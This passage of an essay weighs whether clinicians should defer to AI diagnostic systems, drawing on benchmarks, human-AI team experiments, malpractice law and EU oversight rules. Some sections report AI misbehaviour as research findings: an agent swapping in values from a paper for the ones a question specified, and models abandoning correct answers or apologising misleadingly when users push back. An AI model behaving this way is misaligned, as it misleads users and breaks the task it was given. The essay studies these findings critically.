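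The complex cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that isn't there. As the base-rate example shows, a system that names the right disease in 83% of puzzling cases might still alarm many people who only have a headache. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that should provide some of the missing evidence. Real patients will use the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

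Researchers from the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested a language model on real emergency cases. It gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of them, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's o1, which was already old by then. This 12-point lead can't be compared directly with MAI-DxO's much larger one, because the models, cases and physicians were all different. The model worked from medical profiles and patient histories. A doctor at the bedside can also see that a patient is struggling to breathe, which the model can't take into account unless someone has written it down.

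### One system, different tasks

A system's score on one task can be a poor guide to its performance on a closely related one. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study in which researchers gave each of 21 general-purpose language models 29 standard cases in stages and scored its answers at every stage. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), the models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a clinician who knows only that a model usually reaches the right final diagnosis can't assume its first list is equally good, and doctors use that list to decide which tests to order.

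Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested five models on 63 physics problems that asked them to derive published results and 43 that asked what would follow if the theoretical conditions were different. The models got between 49% and 68% of the first set completely right, and between 19% and 74% of the second set without tools. These ranges imply that the model that did worst on the second set scored at least 30 points lower there than on the first, while the one that did best scored at least 6 points higher. A physicist who chose a model by its score on published results could easily pick the wrong one for new work.

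The tools a system has can also change its answers in unexpected ways. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, once with web access and once without. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with the web and 46 without. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times, but not the same set of problems. On one problem, when it had web access, it used starting values from a relevant paper instead of the ones the question specified. It didn't make that mistake without the web.

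GLM 5.3, a weaker model, solved 26 problems without the web but only 21 with it, largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. When errors cluster like this, a record contains less information than the number of cases suggests. If a diagnostic system misreads every scan from one faulty machine, 50 errors may be evidence of only one weakness.

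Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once under each condition, so chance could explain some of these differences. Astra had the best result, with 49 correct answers out of 50, but if those problems were a random sample of their kind, its long-run success rate could plausibly be as low as about 89%. That would still be excellent, but it would mean about one error in every nine problems instead of one in fifty.

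However, the problems weren't a random sample of physics, because contributors had to choose ones with a definite answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. Some fields have many more of these than others. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach such a calculation only after building a theory and finding a good question. In their experience, current agents don't share physicists' sense of which questions are interesting. A physicist therefore has good reason to accept Astra's answer to a difficult integral, but the score gives her no reason to let it choose her next research project.

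### When the grader is wrong

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers, which becomes a problem when a system is better than the people who supply them. Chandra and colleagues at first marked as wrong several of Astra's answers that turned out to be right. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions.

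If nobody had checked again, the record would have understated Astra's accuracy. Suppose an answer key to 100 problems contains 5 mistakes. A system that gets 99 problems right, and misses one that the key has right, will score only 94. A system that gets 95 right but makes the same 5 mistakes as the key will score 100. Near the top of the scale, a high score may therefore reflect agreement with the graders rather than accuracy.

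Chandra and colleagues checked the disagreements between the system and the answer key. This finds cases where the system is right and the key is wrong, but not cases where both give the same wrong answer. Two people working independently are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number by accident, but they may if both trust the same faulty formula in a published paper. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely.

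The physicists could correct the key because recognising a good solution is often easier than finding one. Once they knew where to look, they could recheck the calculation. Similarly, if a system suggests a disease a doctor hadn't thought of, she may be able to confirm it with a blood test. But this doesn't help if the system estimates survival from hundreds of variables and she has no way to check the estimate today.

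The MAI-DxO study used the journal's published diagnoses as the standard, so the participating physicians didn't determine the right answers. In the earlier version, another language model judged whether each proposed diagnosis matched the published one. The researchers checked 112 of its judgements against those of doctors, who disagreed with it in 5 cases. In 4 of these, the doctors thought it had marked a correct diagnosis as wrong, so its mistakes mostly lowered scores.

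The problem is worse when graders have only their own opinion of what a good answer looks like. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* (Eryol, 2026) lists a study that compared two language models with expert and novice vets on 15 simulated cases in animal reproduction. A panel of experts scored each answer for quality from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. Such a panel can tell a novice's answer from an expert's, but if a model proposed a treatment better than any the experts knew of, they might give it a low score because it was unfamiliar. A hospital has the same problem if it tests a scan-reading system against the majority view of its radiologists, because the system can never appear more accurate than that view.

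### Where events or proof checkers decide

Graders don't have to be as good as the system if something other than their own judgment determines who is right. In chess, spectators can see who won without understanding the winning moves, so people have excellent evidence that chess programs are better than they are. Eryol cites research by Anicker on how this has changed professional chess, including who or what players accept as the authority on performance.

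Mathematics is similar when a proof is written in a form that a computer can check. The program that checks the proof doesn't have to be able to find it. Chandra and colleagues list other famous problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize. Astra's calculations in physics also have definite answers, but people had to work those out.

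Forecasts can be scored by comparing them with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. A single event is weak evidence of skill, since even an excellent forecaster's 80% predictions will fail a fifth of the time, but an average over several hundred events can show who is better without anyone having to judge the forecasters' reasoning.

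For a fair comparison, AI systems and human forecasters have to answer the same questions on the same day, because someone who answers a week later has a week's more news. Researchers who save time by using past events must also make sure that the outcomes weren't in the system's training data. They can only score questions that have been resolved, and a superb record of predicting elections and prices a month ahead doesn't show that a system can predict the state of the world in 2050.

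Some medical predictions can be checked against something other than expert judgment. A biopsy can show that both the radiologist and the AI system were wrong, and whether a patient survived is not a matter of opinion. However, doctors don't biopsy every nodule, and no later event can show whether advice about which treatment best suits a patient's life was right. The same is true of a historian's interpretation of a war.

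### What the clinician needs to know, and who can find out

For the record to give the clinician good reason to believe "malignant" about this patient, several things have to be true:

- It belongs to the version of the system that she is using, with the same settings and the same task. MAI-DxO's accuracy in the earlier study ranged from 80% to 86% depending on how its makers set it up, even with the same underlying model.
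- The people tested resembled this patient in the respects that affect accuracy, and there were enough of them.
- It shows how often the output "malignant" is correct where cancer is about as common as it is among her patients.
- It compares the system with someone like her, who has the information she actually has.
- The correct answers came from a source at least as good as the system, such as biopsies.

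The second condition overlaps with Lange's requirement that the question fall within the domain where a system has a validated record. The other conditions matter just as much, and a system with a very high score can still fail any of them.

The clinician can check some of this herself. She can look up the software version, find out whether the developers tested it on patients with scars, and estimate how common cancer is in her clinic. She usually can't tell whether the test data were clean or correctly labelled, because the developers may not publish that information. The social indicators of reliability that Durán describes, such as replication by other groups, help with this, but they concern the system in general, not its performance in her hospital.

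Her hospital can measure that performance by running the system for some months without showing anyone its outputs, then comparing its verdicts and the clinicians' with the confirmed diagnoses. This tests the system and the clinicians on the same patients under the same conditions. If their errors were independent, the hospital would need about 300 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 93% and 86% accuracy. For the same chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the retinal study, it would need more than 6,000. Most hospitals could collect 300 cases, but a small one might never collect 6,000, and hardly any could collect that many from patients with scars alone.

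Only developers, regulators or large hospital networks can collect enough cases to measure small differences in accuracy or to compare accuracy in rare groups. If none of them has done so, the clinician doesn't know that the system is better than she is for a patient like this. The duty to defer depends on what she knows, so it doesn't yet apply to her. She should still give the output some weight. If the system was right about 93% of all patients and nobody has looked separately at those with scars, it would be strange to treat its prediction for such a patient as worthless.

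## Whether people judge better when they defer

When the stakes are high, a person usually makes the final decision, even if an AI system has analysed the case. In medicine, patients therefore depend on how accurate the clinician is with the system's help, which may differ from how accurate the system is alone. Preemptionists expect her to become less accurate if she mixes her own judgement with the output of a better system. On a total evidence view, combining the two can make her more accurate if she weighs them well. Researchers have compared people alone, AI alone and the two together in well over a hundred experiments.

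### Who was stronger alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 such experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* In almost all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they expressed each difference in standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. On average, letting the stronger one decide would therefore have been more accurate.

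The result depended heavily on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments, participants from the same pool used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
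|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who judges hotel reviews barely better than chance probably can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

A duty to defer applies only when the AI is better than the person, and in the experiments where it was, the preemptionists' prediction was right on average. Participants would have judged four more hotel reviews in every hundred correctly if they had copied the AI. The bird result fits the total evidence view, because people gained nine points from an adviser that was worse than they were. Preemptionists can accept this result too, since they don't count an adviser as an authority for people who are better than it.

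Weighing an AI's output against one's own judgment should help most when a person has evidence the AI lacks. Neither task tests this case, because the participants judged the same text or picture as the AI and so had little extra evidence. A clinician who has seen three years of earlier scans that the AI has not seen has a better chance of improving on its output than someone rereading a hotel review.

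### What newer models have changed

Most of the AI in those experiments was much simpler than a modern language model. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the 8 that had the most unusual results. The margins of error for the old and new figures overlap, so the shortfall hasn't clearly grown, but better models haven't removed it.

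Trials in diagnosis follow the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Physicians who had a language model scored 76% and those who didn't scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

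*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians that used a more structured procedure. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and then the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. Clinicians were right 85% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% for clinicians who used ordinary resources. This gain was much larger than in the 2024 trial, perhaps partly because of the procedure, though the cases and the AI also differed. The AI alone scored 90%. The trial was too small to distinguish that reliably from 85% or 82%, but it provides no evidence that the clinicians improved on the AI's accuracy.

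*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. These figures show the help was useful, but a preemptionist would want to know whether the doctors would have done even better by copying the AI's diagnoses.

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* compared human experts with a language model on 200 hospital cases and found that the experts were still more accurate. Their first diagnoses were right in 162 cases. The model, which used those diagnoses as a reference, disagreed with 42 of them, and the expert was wrong in 28 of those 42 cases. When the model agreed, the expert was wrong in only 10 of 158. Disagreement was therefore a good warning sign, but the model's help didn't substantially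 raise the experts' diagnostic accuracy. One possible reason is that an expert who is warned of a mistake still has to find the right diagnosis. The model did help the experts to recognise uncertain cases and to explain their diagnoses.

### Combining judgements by a rule

People and AI can do better together than either alone if nobody has to decide whom to trust in each case. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* pooled doctors' and language models' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or models, whether alone or in groups of their own kind. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to doctors and models making systematically different errors, which cancel out.

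Several doctors together can improve on a system that is more accurate than any of them. In the earlier example, the system is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, each clinician is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. The system's verdict then counts for odds of 9 to 1 and each clinician's for 4 to 1. One clinician who disagrees with the system should never outvote it. But two who agree with each other count for 16 to 1, so they are right in 64% of the cases in which they both disagree with it. If the system's accuracy rises to 98%, or odds of 49 to 1, it takes three clinicians to outvote it. Real doctors have similar training and often make the same mistakes, so in practice it would take more.

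*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) develops this into a formal theory, in which a team's gains depend on how much its members' errors overlap and how well their confidence indicates whether they are right. The Copenhagen emergency calls, described earlier, show the effect of overlapping errors. Hildt reports that the dispatchers missed every patient the software missed, and others too. Their judgement therefore couldn't have corrected the software's misses.

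*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested the second condition by giving people advice from AI systems that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often a person using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and the same person alone. An AI that reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong helps its user recognize which answers to override, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

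### Ignoring a good adviser

*Under-reliance* means rejecting an AI's advice when it is right. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw the verdict of an AI that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answers. They earned extra money for each correct answer. Their accuracy was 55.5% without the AI and 53.9% with it. Buijsman attributes this to participants keeping their first answer in 72% of their disagreements with the AI.

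Stubbornness alone can't explain these figures. If the participants had changed their answer in a random 28% of their disagreements with an adviser that was right 86% of the time, their accuracy would have risen by 8 or 9 points. Either they changed their answers mostly when the AI was wrong, or the AI was less accurate on the reviews they saw than it was overall. The second explanation is plausible in this kind of research. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) used a similar task, on which a simple model can reach about 87% accuracy, but its model was wrong about 8 of the 20 reviews that participants judged. If something similar happened in Schemmer's experiment, the participants had better reason to keep their own answers than the 86% figure suggests.

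People also respond weakly to information about a model's accuracy. In a study by Yin and colleagues, which Buijsman also cites, participants told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate still agreed with it 75% of the time. A clinician who has read a system's record may therefore still give its output too little or too much weight.

### Leaning on a good adviser

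*Over-reliance* means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. In the best-known experiment on it, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They judged only the applicants' mathematical ability, and he could check their answers because the applications came from a survey that had tested it. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told them how accurate it was.

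Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the recruiters' accuracy from Dell'Acqua's regression results:

| AI the recruiters had | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Less accurate | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the more accurate of these two systems spent less time on each application and clicked on fewer of its details. They also did slightly worse, though chance could easily explain a gap of one point. The gap was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Collins doubts that a new experiment would reproduce this result, partly because it was only just significant. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters did better with either system than with no AI. A popular book by Ethan Mollick, which Collins quotes, wrongly says that recruiters with the better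 AI did worse than those with none.

Recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% by always following it. They scored 74%, so they must have overruled it in at least a tenth of cases. Dell'Acqua concludes that they followed it too readily, but overruling it lowered their score. Their lower effort may have made these overrides worse. Collins would remove people from prediction tasks like this one.

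Dell'Acqua sees it differently because of the model behind his experiment, in which a worker examines a case herself only if the AI leaves enough doubt to make the effort worthwhile. A better AI leaves less doubt, so she examines fewer cases. The model also assumes that she always finds the right answer when she makes the effort, so deferring can only make her less accurate. But the recruiters in the experiment were right only 72% of the time without AI. A duty to defer is meant for people like them, who remain less accurate than the system even when they try.

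Following an AI does much more harm on tasks the AI does badly. Buijsman cites an experiment with 758 management consultants. On a business problem for which GPT-4 lacked some of the context, consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those who didn't. A short training session in using GPT-4 made their answers even worse, perhaps because it gave them more confidence in the tool.

### The accuracy of the decision

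Buijsman uses these failures against philosophers who defend opaque systems on the grounds that the systems are accurate. He takes them to be arguing that a more accurate system leads to better outcomes. But outcomes depend on what people do with the system's outputs, and people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, so an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. He adds that institutions improve by letting people challenge decisions and by finding out why mistakes happened, and both are harder if nobody can explain the outputs.

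His conclusion gives hospitals a good reason to test clinicians and a system together before relying on the system's own score, but it is less of a problem for the duty to defer. The participants who kept most of their first answers weren't deferring, so their results can't show that deference works badly. The consultants did rely on a worse source, but nobody claims they had a duty to.

Buijsman also hopes that explanations will help people rely on AI in the right cases. He grants that the usual kinds have made little difference, but argues that they didn't give people any real understanding of the system. In a few studies, explanations that made an answer easier to check did reduce over-reliance. Of the two large reviews, the one by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024 found no significant effect of explanations, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it came with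 explanations.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) suggests how both findings could be true. Its participants made slightly better use of an AI's advice when it came with an explanation in words, but they overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI in general, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Being more willing to follow the AI helps if it is usually right.

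Less over-reliance isn't always an improvement. Someone who always defers to a system that is right 90% of the time will follow all of its wrong advice, but may still be more accurate than anyone who tries to pick out the mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with the help of a language model. The researchers tried adding a warning, highlighting uncertain words, and hinting at the answer without stating it. Each method reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but generally didn't make people better at following the model only when it was right.

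### Losing the skill to disagree

Most of these experiments last an hour or so, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their results don't show what happens to people's skills in the long run. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find them. Doctors there found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI afterwards.

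If the AI caused this drop, doctors who had got used to it were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would once have found one. But the study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because doctors may find more adenomas with AI than they used to find without it.

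People can also become less watchful within a single experiment. Buijsman describes a study by Spatola (2024) in which a chatbot helped people with reasoning puzzles and then became less accurate. People who had seen only its answers kept relying on it as much as before. The more they had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did overall.

Loss of skill gives a doctor no reason to doubt today's output, and it strengthens the case for deferring because it widens the gap between the system's accuracy and hers. The harm comes later, when the system fails or isn't available, or when she has to judge whether it still works. A hospital can reduce it by having doctors do some examinations without AI and recording how well they do, but patients in those examinations may get less accurate care.

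### When the system gives way

A language model may back down when a user argues with it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a study from September 2026, tested 14 models by asking for facts, explanations and advice and then challenging their answers, for example by replying "That's completely false". The models kept their claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in under 2%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in fewer than 1% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%, but the more capable models weren't consistently firmer.

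About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were right, so a model that changed its answer when challenged was usually abandoning a correct one. If a model drops 15% of its answers when challenged, whether or not they are right, a user who challenges 100 answers will cause it to drop about 14 correct ones and fewer than one wrong one.

A clinician who gets a model to agree with her in this way learns almost nothing about the patient, though she may feel more confident. She should ask for the model's diagnosis before she gives her own, and treat that first answer as the evidence. A later change in its answer may be informative if she has given it a new fact, such as the lack of growth, but probably isn't if she has only told it that it is wrong.

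Polite replies can also mislead users. The models apologised in a third of replies but kept their claim in most of those, so a user might think a model had corrected itself when it hadn't. When users challenged health advice, the models referred them to someone else, such as a doctor, in 57% of replies, which is little help to a user who is a doctor.

### Which policy the evidence favours

The evidence favours full deference when one person has to answer a question and the system is clearly more accurate on it than she is, has all her relevant evidence, and makes mistakes she can't recognise. Under these conditions, people who mix in their own judgement are usually more accurate than they would be alone but less accurate than the system. These conditions will hold more often as systems improve.

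Weighing works better when the person is at least as accurate as the system or has evidence that it lacks. It also helps if the two make different errors and the system's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Even then, the best results so far come from combining the judgements by a fixed rule, as in the pooled diagnoses and Wittman's scale. The total evidence view is therefore right that a less accurate person's judgement can be valuable, but she may not be the best person to decide how much it should count.

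Dividing the work is promising, but there is less evidence for it. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments also differed in other ways. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. The Swedish breast screening study described earlier is a good practical example. According to Buijsman, the screening detected more cancers and took much less of the radiologists' time. Either the radiologist or the AI system could send a woman for further tests, so neither had to defer to the other.

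A hospital that compares an AI system with its clinicians should also test how the clinicians perform with the system's help. If they do worse than the system alone, they should defer to it more often, or the hospital should give them a different part of the work.

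## Whether a duty about belief becomes a duty to act

A clinician can defer completely to an AI system about how likely a disease is and still not know what to do about it. Holm explains that reasoning about what to do needs factual premises, such as the probability of cancer, and evaluative ones about how good or bad each result would be for the patient. The system's prediction supplies only factual premises, so no choice of treatment follows from it alone, however accurate it is.

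### Two patients with the same risk

Suppose a system estimates that a patient has a 20% risk of a disease, no further test is available, and doctor and patient both accept the figure. Let *p* be the probability of disease, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *C* the cost of treating someone who doesn't, such as needless side effects. Treatment then has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worth having if

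*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Ruth dreads the disease and wouldn't much mind the side effects. For her, the benefit of treating the disease is nine times the harm of needless treatment. Omar is a violinist, and the drug might numb his fingertips, so for him the benefit is only three times the harm.

| | *B* | *C* | Threshold | Expected gain from treatment at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
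| Ruth | 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 |
| Omar | 3 | 1 | 25% | 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 |

Ruth should have the treatment and Omar shouldn't, although both of them believe exactly what the system reported.

The formula also shows when deferring about a probability makes a practical difference. If the doctor's own estimate had been 15%, she would have given both patients the same advice as at 20%. But if the system had reported 30% for Omar, relying on her own 15% would have led her to advise him against a worthwhile treatment. Once she knows what Omar cares about, using the less accurate figure means giving him worse advice. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, describe a prima facie moral obligation to treat patients on the basis of the most accurate information available. They think it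 would be unethical for a clinician to prefer a source she knows to be inferior. Such a principle connects the duty to believe with a duty to act, but the action required still depends on the patient's values.

A system that returns a label instead of a probability can hide this dependence. Suppose it returns "disease" only when the probability is above 50%. Anyone who treats patients according to the label acts as if *B* and *C* were equal. Ruth's label would be "no disease", and if her doctor withheld treatment for that reason, she would miss a treatment she has good reason to want. Whoever set the threshold at 50% made a value judgement, and the system's accuracy is no evidence that Ruth would agree with it.

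A system could ask Ruth and Omar what matters to them and calculate a threshold for each. It might do this better than a hurried doctor, in which case its advice would deserve considerable weight. But the evaluative premises would still come from the patients, and a record of correct diagnoses wouldn't show that the system was good at eliciting them. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 articles and found a similar division of labour. Several suggest that patients may expect a physician to judge the significance of an AI's output and relate it to their preferences and concerns.

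### Consulting a system and following it

A clinician who never runs the lung scan through the system doesn't know that it would return "malignant". The duty to defer depends on what she knows, so she has no duty to believe that verdict. But it would be strange if she could avoid all criticism by not using the system.

The epistemologist Sanford Goldberg offers an explanation in *Should Have Known* (2017). On his account, a person should have known something if other people were entitled to expect her to know it, even if none of her evidence at the time pointed to it. They can be entitled to expect this because of her role in a legitimate social practice. Patients can expect a doctor to know about a drug's recently discovered dangers, for example, because keeping up with such discoveries is part of practising medicine.

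If radiologists routinely run lung scans through a validated system, patients can expect their clinician to have seen its result. She then has a duty to consult it. If she doesn't, and the system classified a nodule as malignant, she should have known about the classification. Before the practice existed, a patient might have wished for its result but couldn't have expected it, even if the system was already as accurate.

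A common practice can't create a duty to believe an AI system's outputs in the way it might create a duty to look at them. If every hospital in a country bought a poor system, clinicians might have a duty to look at its outputs, but the system's popularity would be no evidence that those outputs were true.

The way people describe a system can blur these duties. Partridge and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, who check patients for melanoma. Twenty-five had used AI tools to do this. The clinicians described AI as one tool among many, a check on a decision they had already made, a second opinion when they were unsure, or an "expert guide" to use before deciding. Many worried that beginners who used it as a guide would never develop their own judgement.

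Partridge and colleagues infer that calling AI an expert guide seems to oblige clinicians to follow it, because it is hard to justify ignoring an acknowledged expert. The clinicians didn't report feeling this obligation, though they did seem more comfortable overruling AI when they thought of it as a checker. Partridge and colleagues recognise that how the AI is described doesn't change how often it is right, and they doubt that clinicians can defend their freedom to overrule a system they know is more accurate than they are.

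One dermatologist said they would remove a mole that still seemed suspicious even if the AI classified it as benign. This could be a refusal to defer, or it could reflect a low threshold for treatment. If missing a melanoma is 49 times as bad as removing a harmless mole, removal is worthwhile when the probability of melanoma is above 2%. So a dermatologist could fully accept an AI's estimate of 5%, agree that the mole is probably benign, and still be right to remove it.

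### Ignoring a correct system or following a wrong one

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor's conduct was unreasonable and that it caused harm. Lawsuits over AI advice are therefore likely to concern doctors who ignored a correct output or followed a wrong one.

In 2019 Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, predicted that under existing malpractice law, doctors would eventually lose the first kind of case. Courts in the United States typically compare a doctor with a competent physician in the same speciality. Froomkin and his colleagues argued that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better, the law will require it as the standard of care. But they feared that doctors would rely on machines too much, and that the quality of care could fall because nobody could see how the machines worked. They wanted legislators or courts to change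 the liability rules so that physicians would keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

By contrast, Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors in England currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, and that a better average score wouldn't be enough to create one. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. To judge negligence, English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did, and whether that opinion has a logical basis.

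She does think that doctors can have a duty to *use* a system, but only if regulators have approved it and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it. Doctors must also know what it is for, what data its developers used, and where it performs badly. If all these conditions are met, a doctor who doesn't use the system should have to explain why. Good reasons include that it wasn't available, that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or that the patient refused, but unease about AI isn't enough on its own.

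English courts have examined failures to use other diagnostic technology. Berz cites a 1999 case in which serious harm was unlikely, but the possibility of it made failing to refer the patient indefensible. The threshold formula gives the same result, because even an unlikely disease can justify a test or treatment when the benefit of catching it is large enough.

On Berz's account, a duty to *follow* an output also requires that the doctor be able to understand, in medical terms, why the system made the recommendation. Even then, she may depart from it if she can give a clinical reason. This condition resembles the Explanation View, which Holm defends for decisions that doctors and patients share. Courts that applied it strictly would excuse a doctor who ignored an extremely reliable warning because it came without reasons. The heat maps and simplified models that Berz suggests also have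 the weaknesses described earlier. Berz's condition is easier to defend as a legal rule than as an epistemic one, because doctors may have to justify their decisions to a patient or a judge.

To illustrate the second kind of case, Berz imagines a doctor who doesn't investigate further because a tool failed to flag a brain tumour. If an official body had recommended the tool, her reliance on it would normally count as reasonable. It might not if she had used the tool outside its intended purpose or on a kind of patient for whom nobody had validated it, or if she had ignored symptoms that pointed to a tumour. When a mistake could be grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its output, she may also have a duty to check the output by conventional means. If an examination or laboratory test confirms the output, she can reasonably rely on it even if the system is inscrutable.

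A doctor can therefore ignore a correct output without being negligent, and she can be negligent in following a system that is usually right. Negligence depends on whether her decision was reasonable given what she knew or should have known. This makes records important. In a 2010 case that Berz discusses, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments, so the court judged the injured worker's evidence more favourably. Berz argues that courts could draw similar inferences against a hospital that had a duty to record an AI's outputs and didn't.

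None of the judgments Berz relies on involved AI, so her article is an argument about how courts should extend existing principles. If they accept it, doctors will have a legal incentive to follow endorsed systems, since they will have to explain departing from one but usually not following it. Some will follow an output even when they have evidence against it that wasn't available to the system. That is close to the over-reliance Froomkin and colleagues feared, though it would come from official endorsement rather than accuracy alone. A hospital could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on facts that justify a departure, such as a nodule that hasn't grown in three years.

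### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act contains rules meant to preserve people's ability to depart from a system's output. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. Under that article, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it when necessary, and stop the system.

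Hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could help a court find out what a doctor saw.

These rules don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

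According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, most medical devices that use AI will count as high-risk under the AI Act because an outside body has to assess them before sale. Industry groups asked unsuccessfully for medical devices to be regulated only through the device laws. A separate proposal to revise those laws could still limit how far the Act applies to medical devices.

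The Act requires that an overseer be *able* to override a system, but it doesn't require her to trust her own judgement over its output. A hospital would probably break the oversight rules, once they apply, if it forced clinicians to enter the system's verdict every time, but probably not if it told them to follow the system unless they had specific grounds for doubt. This distinction matters because people often override good advice, as the experiments on hotel reviews and job applications suggest. The power to override is most valuable when something has clearly gone wrong, such as a mislabelled scan or a sudden run of false alarms.

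### The patient's right to refuse

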